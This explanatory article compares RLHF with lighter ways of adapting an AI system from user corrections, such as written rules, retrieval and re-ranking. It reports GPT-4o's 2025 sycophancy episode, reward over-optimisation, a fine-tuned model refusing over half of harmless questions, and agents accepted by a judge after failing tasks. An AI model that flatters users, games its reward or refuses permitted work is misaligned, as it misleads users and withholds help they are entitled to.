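# Adapting an AI system from user corrections: rules, retrieval and re-ranking compared with full RLHF

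## What a correction can change

Adapting an AI system from user corrections means changing how it behaves in future because a user signalled that an output should have been different. The signal can be an edit to a draft, a rejected suggestion, a choice of the second answer over the first, or a complaint about the tone. Most of these systems run on a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The model computes that distribution using billions of numbers called weights.

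A developer can act on user corrections through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or through lightweight adaptation. RLHF retrains the model's weights to raise a score learned from people's judgements. Lightweight adaptation takes fewer resources and changes the system's behaviour without retraining the whole model. The developer can write a new instruction, store the corrected text and show it to the model when a similar request arrives, or have the model generate several answers and pick one. These methods can leave the model's weights unchanged. To choose between the two approaches, the developer needs to know which errors lightweight adaptation can repair and what its drawbacks are.

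Suppose an AI assistant drafts emails for one manager. It gives her a 180-word draft with two exclamation marks and the request at the end. She cuts it to 90 words, deletes both exclamation marks, moves the request to the top and sends it. She doesn't explain her edits, and she will ask for another email tomorrow.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, models learning from corrections as a series of rounds. In each round, the user supplies a context, the system responds, and the user revises the response according to a preference that she never states. The system should keep the total edit distance between its responses and the revisions low, so by this measure a correction has worked if the user changes less next time. Gao and colleagues chose edits because annotators' comparisons are expensive and users seldom compare two answers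 in ordinary work, whereas anyone who revises a draft before sending it has already produced an edit.

### Where a correction can act

Before the model drafts the manager's email, the system assembles an input from her request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and perhaps some stored examples of earlier emails. The model then generates a draft. Many systems also check the draft, or select one from several. A correction can change any of these steps.

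At the input, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, give a compact formula:

y = f( q ⊕ φ(C) )

Here q is the request, C is everything the system has stored about this user, φ extracts the relevant part of C, ⊕ joins that part to the request, f is the model and y is the answer. A correction at this point changes C or φ but not f. For the manager, the system might add to C a rule ("keep emails under 100 words, put the request first, no exclamation marks") or the draft before and after her edit. A summary of her preferences can lose detail, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a search through her stored emails can return irrelevant ones. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that such methods generalise poorly when they rely on a few examples, and that the model can take in only a limited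 amount of text at once.

A correction can also act on the model itself, temporarily or permanently. A temporary correction shifts the probabilities of candidate tokens during generation, or the internal activations from which the model computes them, without changing the weights. This gives fine control but requires access to the model's internals, which the owner of a closed commercial model usually does not grant. Pan and colleagues also warn that shifting activations can damage unrelated tasks. A permanent correction changes the weights. Standard RLHF does this across the model, while an adapter adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Developers can train one adapter for all users or one for each. Individual adapters fit each user more closely, but the storage and computation they require grow with the number of users.

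The last place a correction can act is the selection step. A short program could count words and exclamation marks and send back any draft that breaks the manager's limits. A reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score answers, could rank several drafts and return the best, a procedure called best-of-n. Neither method needs access to the language model's internals, but both make the user wait longer. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) notes that the performance of such methods depends on whether the base model can generate good drafts.

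Surveys cover largely the same methods but group them differently. Pan and his co-authors sort methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding (the token-by-token generation of text). *Beyond Tokens* (2026) groups them into prompting, manipulation of the model's internal representations, and decoding algorithms. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate training-time methods from inference-time ones and put models of the user in a separate group.

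A manager might make the same edit to an AI-drafted email for several different reasons, and the right fix depends on what caused the problem. If nobody told the assistant that the manager likes short emails, adding a sentence to the input may be enough. If the instruction is already there but the model follows it in only half of its drafts, generating four drafts and discarding the long ones will usually work. If the model rarely produces an acceptable draft whatever the input, there will rarely be a good one to select, and the developer has to consider changing the weights.

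### How RLHF works

The standard RLHF recipe took shape with OpenAI's InstructGPT model in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps, and most later recipes elaborate on them.

After pretraining on web text, a model continues the text it is given but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gives one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then runs on into executive orders, internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Developers therefore teach the model to answer by training it further on examples of requests with good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They usually keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, and measure how far the model drifts from it in later training.

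**Comparisons and a reward model.** The starting model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict those choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

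P(a preferred to b) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(b) − r(a) ) )

Suppose the reward model gives the manager's 90-word version a score of 2.0 and the original draft 0.5. The difference r(b) − r(a) is −1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the short version is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 1/1.22, or about 82 per cent. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability because only the difference matters. A score of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

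Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the choice people made. With the scores above, the loss on this pair is 0.20. If the reward model had ranked the two drafts the other way round by the same margin, the loss would be 1.70, and training would adjust the gap between the scores more than four times as strongly. Over many comparisons, these adjustments move the scores towards an ordering that matches people's choices.

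A comparison records that someone preferred a to b but may hide how strongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a weakness of the format. A comparison also leaves out the reason for the preference. The manager's two versions differ in length, punctuation and order, so one pair cannot show which of these she minded.

**Training against the reward.** The model now generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

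expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The symbol p stands for the distribution of answers that the model in training gives to a prompt, and p₀ for the distribution that the reference model gives. Expected reward is the average score of answers drawn from p, taken over the training prompts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from p₀:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

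The sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows quickly when p gives high probability to answers that were very unlikely under the reference model. Summing over every possible email is infeasible, so the software samples answers from the model being trained and averages the difference between their log-probabilities under the two models. The developers choose the number β, which sets how strongly drift from the starting point is penalised. Lowering β lets the model drift further to raise its score.

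The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. With enough optimisation against it, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a failure known as over-optimisation. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematics that can be followed but ends in wildly wrong answers. He considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because the target is itself a learned model. The penalty slows this decline, but it also slows training.

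Lambert derives the exact solution, which shows the effect of β most clearly. The optimal distribution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model writes short emails 10 per cent of the time and long ones 90 per cent, and the reward gap is still 1.5 in favour of short ones. With β at 1, the optimum raises the share of short emails to 33 per cent, at a KL divergence of 0.20. With the same rewards and β at 0.5, the share reaches 69 per cent and the divergence 1.00.

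The same solution implies a limit on RLHF. If the starting model writes a certain kind of email once in a million attempts, that kind needs a reward advantage of nearly 14 times β to reach even odds. So the penalty that protects the model's other abilities also partly limits it to what it could already do. Developers can relax this limit by using a later checkpoint as the reference, and commercial training does run in many rounds, with new preference data and reward models.

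### One manager, many users

RLHF in this form trains one reward model for all users. If most of the people who supplied comparisons like a warm email with an exclamation mark or two, the reward model will rank the manager's edited version below the draft she rejected, and training will move the assistant further from her taste. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default could not capture every preference among the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

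On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that put user corrections into the model's weights, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree at the expense of accuracy. It changed the model for users generally, whereas a bad rule in one manager's settings would have affected only that manager. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling the update back three days after its release. The repair involved more than one point of intervention, as OpenAI restored an earlier version of the model and promised to refine both its training techniques and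 its system prompts.

Timing also counts against retraining, because the manager wants a better email tomorrow. When OpenAI published that account, the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch, according to Willison (2025).

Methods simpler than full RLHF can also worsen behaviour that nobody complained about. Pan and his co-authors ran a small test on Llama-2-7B-chat, an openly available model from Meta, to make it resist adversarial prompts. Unmodified, it withstood 38 per cent of the attacks in one test set and refused 5 per cent of harmless questions in another. A fine-tuning method raised resistance to 95 per cent, but the model then refused 54 per cent of the harmless questions. A method that screens for unsafe content without retraining reached 98 per cent resistance with 36 per cent refusals. Steering the model's activations did best, with 98 per cent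 resistance and under 1 per cent refusals. The test covered one small, old model, one type of error and a single method of each kind, so the ranking is weak evidence. It also did not compare these methods with RLHF, which Meta had already applied to the model. The more useful finding is that correcting one behaviour can damage another, just as the manager's 100-word limit might also cut short the project summary she wanted in full.

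How much rules, retrieval and re-ranking can correct depends partly on what RLHF adds to a model, which researchers disagree about. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a good prompt might have much the same effect, and Pan and his co-authors cite an experiment in which an untuned model given three examples and one system prompt performed as well as fine-tuned ones. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's manner substantially, but he rejects the larger claim because such gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, and because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has improved base models' reasoning well beyond the problems they trained on. Length, punctuation and the position of a request are matters of style, so on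 either view the lighter methods are promising for the manager's edit. An assistant that keeps misjudging what the recipient already knows would be harder to correct this way.

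## Turning corrections into usable data

The manager's unexplained edit has to be recorded in different forms for a written rule, a stored example, a ranking score and a training run, but the developer has to decide what to record before knowing which method will use it. Many users never edit an answer. They pick one of several answers, click thumbs up or down, complain or leave, and each of these signals leaves out different information.

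### What each kind of correction shows

An edit carries the most information. It contains the text the user accepted and the place and size of every change. It doesn't show why she made the changes or which ones mattered to her. The final text may also fall short of what she wanted, since she may have stopped editing once the email was good enough to send.

Choosing between answers takes less effort, but it only ranks the answers shown. If the assistant offers drafts of 180 and 160 words and the manager picks the shorter, the log records a preference for 160 words, even though she would have chosen a different length given a free choice.

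A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer without indicating what should change, and few users give one. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined the logs of 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found these ratings on 0.6 per cent of turns. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports votes on 2.5 per cent of the 27,587 comments that an AI reviewer of research papers showed its users. Rates are far higher when feedback is part of an agreed procedure. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations.

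The people who click are also unrepresentative. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), 92 per cent of students' ratings of grammar comments were likes, but about half the students never opened the tab that held the comments. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) gives a formula for the problem:

thumbs-down / thumbs-up = κ × (1 − q) / q

Here q is the share of answers that are good, and κ is how many times as likely a user is to click after a bad answer as after a good one. Suppose a dashboard shows two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up. We cannot tell from the clicks alone whether 30 per cent of answers are good and users click about equally often either way (q = 0.3, κ ≈ 0.9), or 70 per cent are good and users click far more readily after a bad one (q = 0.7, κ ≈ 4.7).

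A written complaint can show how an answer should change. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts user feedback into five types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and how to fix it, pointing out an error only, asking for clarification, and praise. In a later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), the same researchers found that more specific feedback helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, repair errors they had planted in good answers. It repaired 49 per cent with no feedback, 60 per cent when told that something was wrong, 66 per cent when told what was wrong and 81 per cent when told how to fix it.

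Corrections are easy to confuse with ordinary follow-up messages. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, counts a message as a correction when the user indicates that the agent got something wrong or departed from the request, but not when the user supplies information the agent could not have had. By that definition, the manager's first "shorter, please" may be new information, but the same words a month later are a correction.

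Silent abandonment is the weakest signal, and researchers disagree about how to use it. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats quitting as a sign that the last answer was probably poor, but calls such signals coarse proxies. *TRACE* (2026) gives an abrupt end to a session the same full weight as a thumbs-down. That weight looks too high given *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of a daily-planning assistant in which 109 of 336 conversations ended with a message the user never answered. Some participants may not have been paying attention, and the assistant may have changed the subject before others could reply. Similarly, if the manager never sends a draft, she may have hated it or simply phoned instead, so it is safer to record "no verdict".

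### One edit, four records

The developer can store the manager's edit in four forms.

| Record | What it holds | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred pair | Her 90-word version ranked above the 180-word draft | Training a reward model or the language model |
| Target text | Her request, with the 90-word version as the answer to produce | An example to retrieve, or supervised fine-tuning |
| Cost | The amount of editing: 114 words, or 0.63 of the draft | Checking whether later drafts need less work |
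| Candidate rule | "Keep emails under 100 words" | An instruction or a program that checks drafts |

Software can produce the pair, the target and the edit cost directly from the two texts. Suppose the request takes up 12 words. Of the draft's 180 words, 78 stay where they were, so she has deleted 102 and inserted 12 at the top. Dividing the total of 114 by the draft's length gives an edit cost of 0.63. (Levenshtein distance, the usual measure, counts replacing one word with another as a single step, so it can come out a little lower.) Edit cost measures effort and can badly misstate how much a change matters. The two exclamation marks add almost nothing to the figure, even if they annoyed her most.

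Turning her edit into a rule requires interpretation, because the edit fits "keep emails under 100 words", "halve every draft" and "leave out the background for this recipient". A language model can propose the wording, as in Gao and colleagues' CIPHER method, but one edit is not enough to establish which rule is right.

### What each record is worth for training

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) compares learning from pairs, targets and costs when all three come from the same edits. The developer starts with a log of cases, each containing a context, the model's response and the user's edited version. After training on this log, the model serves users for further rounds, and the cost in each round is the edit distance between its response and the user's edited version. The training objective is the same as in RLHF, including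 the KL penalty, except that it minimizes editing cost instead of maximizing reward.

The analysis needs an assumption about how people edit, which the paper calls the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

The left side compares how often users turn y into y′ with how often they do the reverse. The π* on the right is the best model under the objective. If that model would write the short email nine times as often as the long one, users must shorten the long email nine times as often as they lengthen the short one. Misra and colleagues also assume that a single edit reaches the ideal answer with probability at least γ, whatever the draft. One round of editing therefore shrinks the gap between the model's distribution of answers and the ideal one to at most 1 − γ times its former size.

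For a model trained on target texts, the bound on the shortfall (how far the model's objective falls short of the best possible) is, up to constants,

shortfall ≤ ε + (1 − γ) × D

where D is the distance between the original model and the ideal. The number of edits needed grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many. No number of edits removes the second term. If users habitually fix half of what bothers them, the model learns to write half-fixed emails.

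Training on pairs has no such floor. The method used here, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It needs only the edited version to be better than the draft, but it needs more edits when the logged texts poorly cover the answers that the candidate models might give. Learning from cost can need the fewest edits when the cost follows a simple pattern and the original model already gives ideal answers a fair probability. Misra and colleagues analyse a cautious version of this method that is impractical to compute, and they did not test it.

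The experiments covered email writing and summarisation. A language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited responses to fit preferences hidden from the assistant, Llama 3.1 8B. The logs held 10,000 emails and 20,000 summaries. A "strong" user applied every preference in each edit, and a "weak" user applied a random subset. The test user was always strong. The figures below are edit distances as a fraction of the response's length, averaged over 200 test rounds, so lower is better.

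| Training | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Targets only | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Pairs only | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

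As the theory predicts, training on targets improves summaries greatly when the log comes from a thorough editor and hardly at all when it comes from a partial one. Pairs hold up better under partial editing, but training on pairs from the thorough editor made the model worse at summaries than no training. Models trained on pairs also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions from the output.

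Combining the signals helped most on summaries. The last row of the table shows a bandit algorithm, which tries each trained model and increasingly favours the one that has needed the least editing. Misra and colleagues highlight that it was at most 0.159 behind the best method in each of the four settings. Training on both signals at once was at most 0.161 behind, and it beat the bandit algorithm in three of the four settings. The 0.002 difference between those maximum gaps is well within the variation between runs.

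These tests used large logs of edits, none of them made by real people. A manager who revised ten emails every working day would need about four years to produce 10,000 edits, so her edits alone could not realistically reproduce the training results. The lesson about partial editing still applies to her. Her revision is good evidence that she prefers it to the draft, but weaker evidence of what she ideally wants.

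### Where the data misleads

An edit usually changes several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from a single before-and-after pair which change mattered. More edits help only if the changes don't always occur together, for instance when the manager moves the request in an email that is already short.

Users also leave some faults uncorrected. In a sample of 100 chatbot conversations from 2019, Don-Yehiya and her co-authors found 48 marked errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. If the manager deletes exclamation marks on Monday but overlooks one on Friday, training on Friday's target text teaches the assistant to use them.

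For the same reason, an accepted output is weak evidence of approval. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and open-source developers. Developers kept 65 per cent of the agent's lines when it wrote virtually all the committed code, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing. But the commits written mostly by the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate per line. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher acceptance could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The vulnerabilities make less scrutiny the more likely explanation.

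A user's thanks can mislead when the user can't see whether the work was done. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models work through 30 simulated tasks a day and train each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In one set of tasks, the customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had completed the work. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the lessons it selected were failures for which a customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, the share of failures among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the final result. The manager's approval of an email's length is therefore much better evidence than her approval of a sales figure she hasn't checked, because she can see how long the email is.

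The log is also limited to corrections of outputs that the system showed. It doesn't cover the drafts a different model would have written, or the tasks she stopped bringing to the assistant. To estimate how much missing sessions could matter, Baumann and colleagues calculate that their average success rating would fall from 73 out of 100 to 51 if a further 30 per cent of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

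### How often chat users give feedback, and how noisy it is

Estimates of how often users give feedback differ widely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 300 chats from a public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, kept 223 after filtering, and found feedback in 77 of them. Only nine of the 101 instances were praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 34 random conversations from another collection, WildChat, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second turns. The developers in Baumann's study pushed back on the agent's work in about 46 per cent of prompts. Nam and colleagues detected positive or negative sentiment in only about 8 per cent of turns.

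Much of this spread probably comes from different definitions of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi count a polite request to label a chart's axis as feedback, while a sentiment detector would miss it. The users also differ, and 34 conversations is a small sample. Still, all of these rates are many times the rate at Google, where users clicked a thumbs button on 0.6 per cent of turns.

Automatically extracting feedback introduces errors. The language model that Don-Yehiya and her co-authors used in 2024 flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 that a person had marked. With a better prompt and a different model, Liu, Zhang and Choi reached 61 per cent precision on full conversations but found only 36 per cent of the feedback. They also noticed users praising models for complying with inappropriate requests, so rewarding every response that earns praise would reinforce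 some of that compliance.

They had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained smaller models on the rewritten answers. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised Vicuna-7B's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions but lowered it from 28.0 to 23.4 on a harder benchmark.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that automated judges undervalue feedback. On real conversations, showing a model the user's complaint raised the share of problems it fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one. Among the large model's revisions, when only the one made with feedback fixed the problem, a judge model preferred it in just 34 per cent of cases. Their automatic check on whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations (a Cohen's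 kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), though well on the planted errors (0.81). They tested revision of a single answer and did no training, so their results strongly support using a complaint to repair the answer at hand but do little to resolve Liu, Zhang and Choi's doubts about training.

A filter model classified 47.9 per cent of the real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A developer training a shared model would discard most of the rest, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, but these corrections are often worth keeping for an assistant that serves one person.

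### What a correction log should hold

The developer cannot reconstruct most of this information afterwards, so the log should capture it when the correction happens.

| Field | Entry for the manager's email | Why later work needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Her words, plus the instructions and examples in the model's input | To find similar requests and to rerun this one after a repair |
| Output shown | The 180-word draft and any alternatives on screen | To form the rejected half of a pair and calculate the cost |
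| Correction | The 90-word version, marked as an edit | To supply the target text and the preferred half of the pair |
| Stated reason | "Too long for him", or blank | To separate changes she made at the same time |
| Intended scope | This email, this recipient, all emails or unknown | To decide where a rule should apply |
| User | An identifier for the manager | To keep her preferences out of other people's drafts |
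| Date | When she made the edit | To let newer corrections override older ones and to hold back recent edits for testing |
| Model version | The model and system prompt in use | To retire corrections for faults that a newer version no longer makes |

Emails that she sends unchanged belong in the log too, marked so they aren't mistaken for explicit approval. Without them, the developer can't tell whether she edits one draft in two or one in twenty.

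The reason and the scope will usually be blank unless the assistant asks for them. A short menu may be enough, and *WildFeedback* (2024) offers usable labels, including style mismatch, insufficient detail and ignored requests. A language model can also guess the reason from the edit, but the log entry should be marked as a guess. Otherwise a later rule may rest on a preference that the manager never expressed.

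## Writing corrections down as rules

A single correction can be written down as a rule, such as "keep emails under 100 words", that can take effect with the next request and stays in place for later ones. Deleting the rule undoes the correction, whereas RLHF spreads a change across the model's weights, where nobody can find and remove it. Most of the evidence on rules comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit a software project's files, run commands and test their own work. Developers often keep an agent's rules in a text file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session.

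Storing a correction does not ensure that the model acts on it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 cases in which one user's coding agents had violated a correction, and used them to build 19 test tasks with 29 preferences to satisfy. Without access to past corrections, the six models tested satisfied 31.6 per cent of the preferences. Mem0, a memory system that retrieves stored corrections, raised this to 42.5 per cent. A list of 29 written rules raised it to 55.0 per cent, so models given the right rule still broke it almost half the time. When the system also checked the work against the rules, compliance reached 70.1 per cent. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, which probably gave them an advantage over Mem0's automatic records, and another user's preferences might be easier or harder to follow.

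### From a correction to a rule

TellOnce automatically turns corrections into rules, and its steps are also useful for a developer doing this by hand. Suppose the manager answers a draft with "Too long. Keep my emails under 100 words from now on."

The system first extracts the requirement. It checks her message for signs of a correction, then uses the recent conversation to identify what she is referring to. A language model identifies what she rejected, what she still accepts and what should change, quoting her message exactly as evidence. The quotations make it harder for the model to invent a preference. Because it needs them, TellOnce learns only from what users write and would miss an edit made without comment, like the manager's original one.

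Then the system decides the rule's scope. "Be brief this time" applies to one email, "from now on" to all later ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this step on 192 instructions, made up of 24 recurring requests each phrased eight ways. The system correctly stored none of the 48 temporary instructions and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. It stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones. The seven mistakes are relatively minor, since a forgotten preference means the manager has to complain once more, while a passing remark stored as a rule could spoil emails for weeks. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

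The third step is to reconcile the new rule with the existing ones. If the list already contains "keep emails under 150 words" and the user gives a new limit, the system should replace the old rule, because adding a second one would leave two limits in force. An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies. In 16 cases from real correction logs, TellOnce chose the right kind of update 15 times, but it also identified the right rule to update in only 13. Its mistakes mostly occurred when several stored rules were similar.

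Next, TellOnce tries to attach a check to the rule. A short program can enforce a word limit, a required field or a fixed value. TellOnce uses such programs only for rules without conditions or exceptions, and has a language model judge compliance with the others against written criteria. It tests each proposed check on three to nine examples, which a second model call labels without seeing the expected answers. If the labels disagree with those answers or the check gives a wrong result, TellOnce revises the check up to three times. A clear rule that still has no reliable check remains in the model's input as guidance, and an ambiguous one stays inactive. In a test with 31 rules, the system correctly recognised 19 as impossible to judge from the evidence it could observe. It produced a fully validated check for eight of the other 12.

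On later requests, TellOnce selects the rules that apply and adds them to the input, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. It can check an action before the agent takes it, a file after the agent writes it, and a reply before the user sees it. In the main experiments, TellOnce could send work that failed a check back for revision up to three times per request.

The last step is to retire obsolete rules. TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. But a newer model may stop making the mistake behind a rule, and users have no reason to report a rule that has become unnecessary. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) therefore recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and, after an upgrade, repeating the original task without the rule.

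Each rule needs a record that supports all these steps. The format below adapts one used for a software team in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) and adds fields for exceptions, the model and retesting.

| Field | Entry for the manager's rule |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Keep the body of the email under 100 words |
| Scope | All emails drafted for this manager |
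| Exceptions | None so far |
| Reason | "Too long" |
| Source | Her message and the draft that prompted it |
| Check | A program counts the words before she sees the draft |
| Added | The date and the model in use |
| Retest | When the model changes |

### How well TellOnce works

Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiment on ClawArena, where agents answer questions and edit files in a workspace that changes over time, and on the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. Three simulated users with hidden preferences corrected the agent during a learning phase. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agent new tasks without further corrections. They counted a violation whenever an answer broke at least one preference that applied to it.

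The comparison covered Mem0, PGMem, Zoro and an agent with no long-term memory. PGMem, which retrieves memories from a graph linked to a profile of the user, had fewer violations than Mem0 and Zoro in every setting. The table gives violations as a percentage of questions.

| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
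| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

The last two columns use the same stored rules, so the difference between them comes from checking and repair. These cut the violation rate by another 15 to 16 percentage points on ClawArena, but by less than three on travel planning. In four of the six settings, switching from PGMem to plain written rules made a bigger difference than adding checks. A developer with little time should probably work on the wording and scope of the rules first, then add checks where the model still breaks them.

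I would trust the direction of these results more than their size. One model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, wrote and checked the rules, and scored the final answers. The scorer did not know which method had produced an answer, but if the model misread a preference in the same way in each role, TellOnce would look better than it is. Compared with records from five real researchers, the simulator was good at judging when a person would object, but it recovered the preference behind the objection only 67 per cent of the time. TellOnce also uses extra computation to learn, select and check rules, and the comparison did not equalise computation across methods.

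### Ripple-down rules

Builders of expert systems faced the same problem decades earlier. Compton and Jansen developed ripple-down rules in papers from 1988 and 1990, after maintaining a system that interpreted thyroid tests for a clinical laboratory. They argued that experts justify a conclusion using features of the case in front of them rather than explain how they reached it, so a rule based on that justification is reliable only in a similar context. When a ripple-down system gives a wrong answer, the expert adds an exception to the old rule without changing the rule itself.

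The manager's corrections about length could produce this tree:

| Rule | Exception to | Condition | Word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Always true | None |
| 1 | Rule 0 | The text is an email | 100 |
| 2 | Rule 1 | She asked for a project summary | None |
| 3 | Rule 2 | The recipient is the director | 250 |

A program starts at rule 0 and moves to a rule's exceptions if that rule's condition holds. The last rule whose condition holds sets the limit. A project summary emailed to the director meets all four conditions, so its limit is 250 words. The correction about summaries for the director cannot affect other emails to her. An ordinary email to her meets the conditions of rules 0 and 1 but not rule 2, so the program never reaches rule 3 and the limit stays at 100 words.

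A new condition must fit the case that went wrong and exclude earlier cases that the parent rule handled correctly. The system stores the case behind each rule to test this. Suppose the short email behind rule 1 and the summary behind rule 2 went to the same supplier. If the manager proposed "the recipient is the supplier" as the condition for rule 2, that condition would lift the limit from both. The software would detect the clash with the stored email, and she would have to name something that distinguishes the summary from the email.

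According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*, the method's main advantage is that a new exception leaves the rest of the tree unaffected. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* says that experts' answers become speculative when they have to judge cases outside their experience, which is a reason to build the tree from errors as they occur. The manager, too, will probably give better answers about a draft she has just rejected than about a list of hypothetical emails.

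The method has drawbacks. Exceptions can nest deeply, and *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes a tree with five levels of exceptions. The basic version gives one conclusion per case, so the manager's assistant would need separate trees for length, tone and the position of the request. If she wanted the same limit in two branches, someone would have to add it twice. Conditions are also harder to test than in a laboratory that worked with measured values. A program can look up the recipient's name, but it may need a language model to decide whether the manager asked for a project summary, and the model can be wrong.

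### Rules that apply too widely or too narrowly

An ordinary list of instructions lacks this structure, so a model may apply a rule far beyond the case that prompted it. In their 2024 work on learning from verbal feedback without overgeneralisation, Stephan and colleagues found that models given a piece of feedback in the prompt also followed it where it was irrelevant. To fix this, they generated artificial requests inside and outside the feedback's scope, then fine-tuned the model to follow the feedback on those inside it and keep its original behaviour on the others. TellOnce tries to get a similar effect without changing the weights, by writing the conditions and exceptions into the rule itself.

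Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty describe a rule that was too broad from the start. It required a coding agent to release every disposable resource once the code had finished with it. A later rule prohibited the agent from releasing network clients created by a shared factory, because the factory manages them. The team noticed the contradiction in a code review and narrowed the first rule. They could resolve it by checking how the software worked. If the manager asks for short emails and also wants every email to give the background, no such fact can resolve the conflict, so the assistant has to ask her which matters more.

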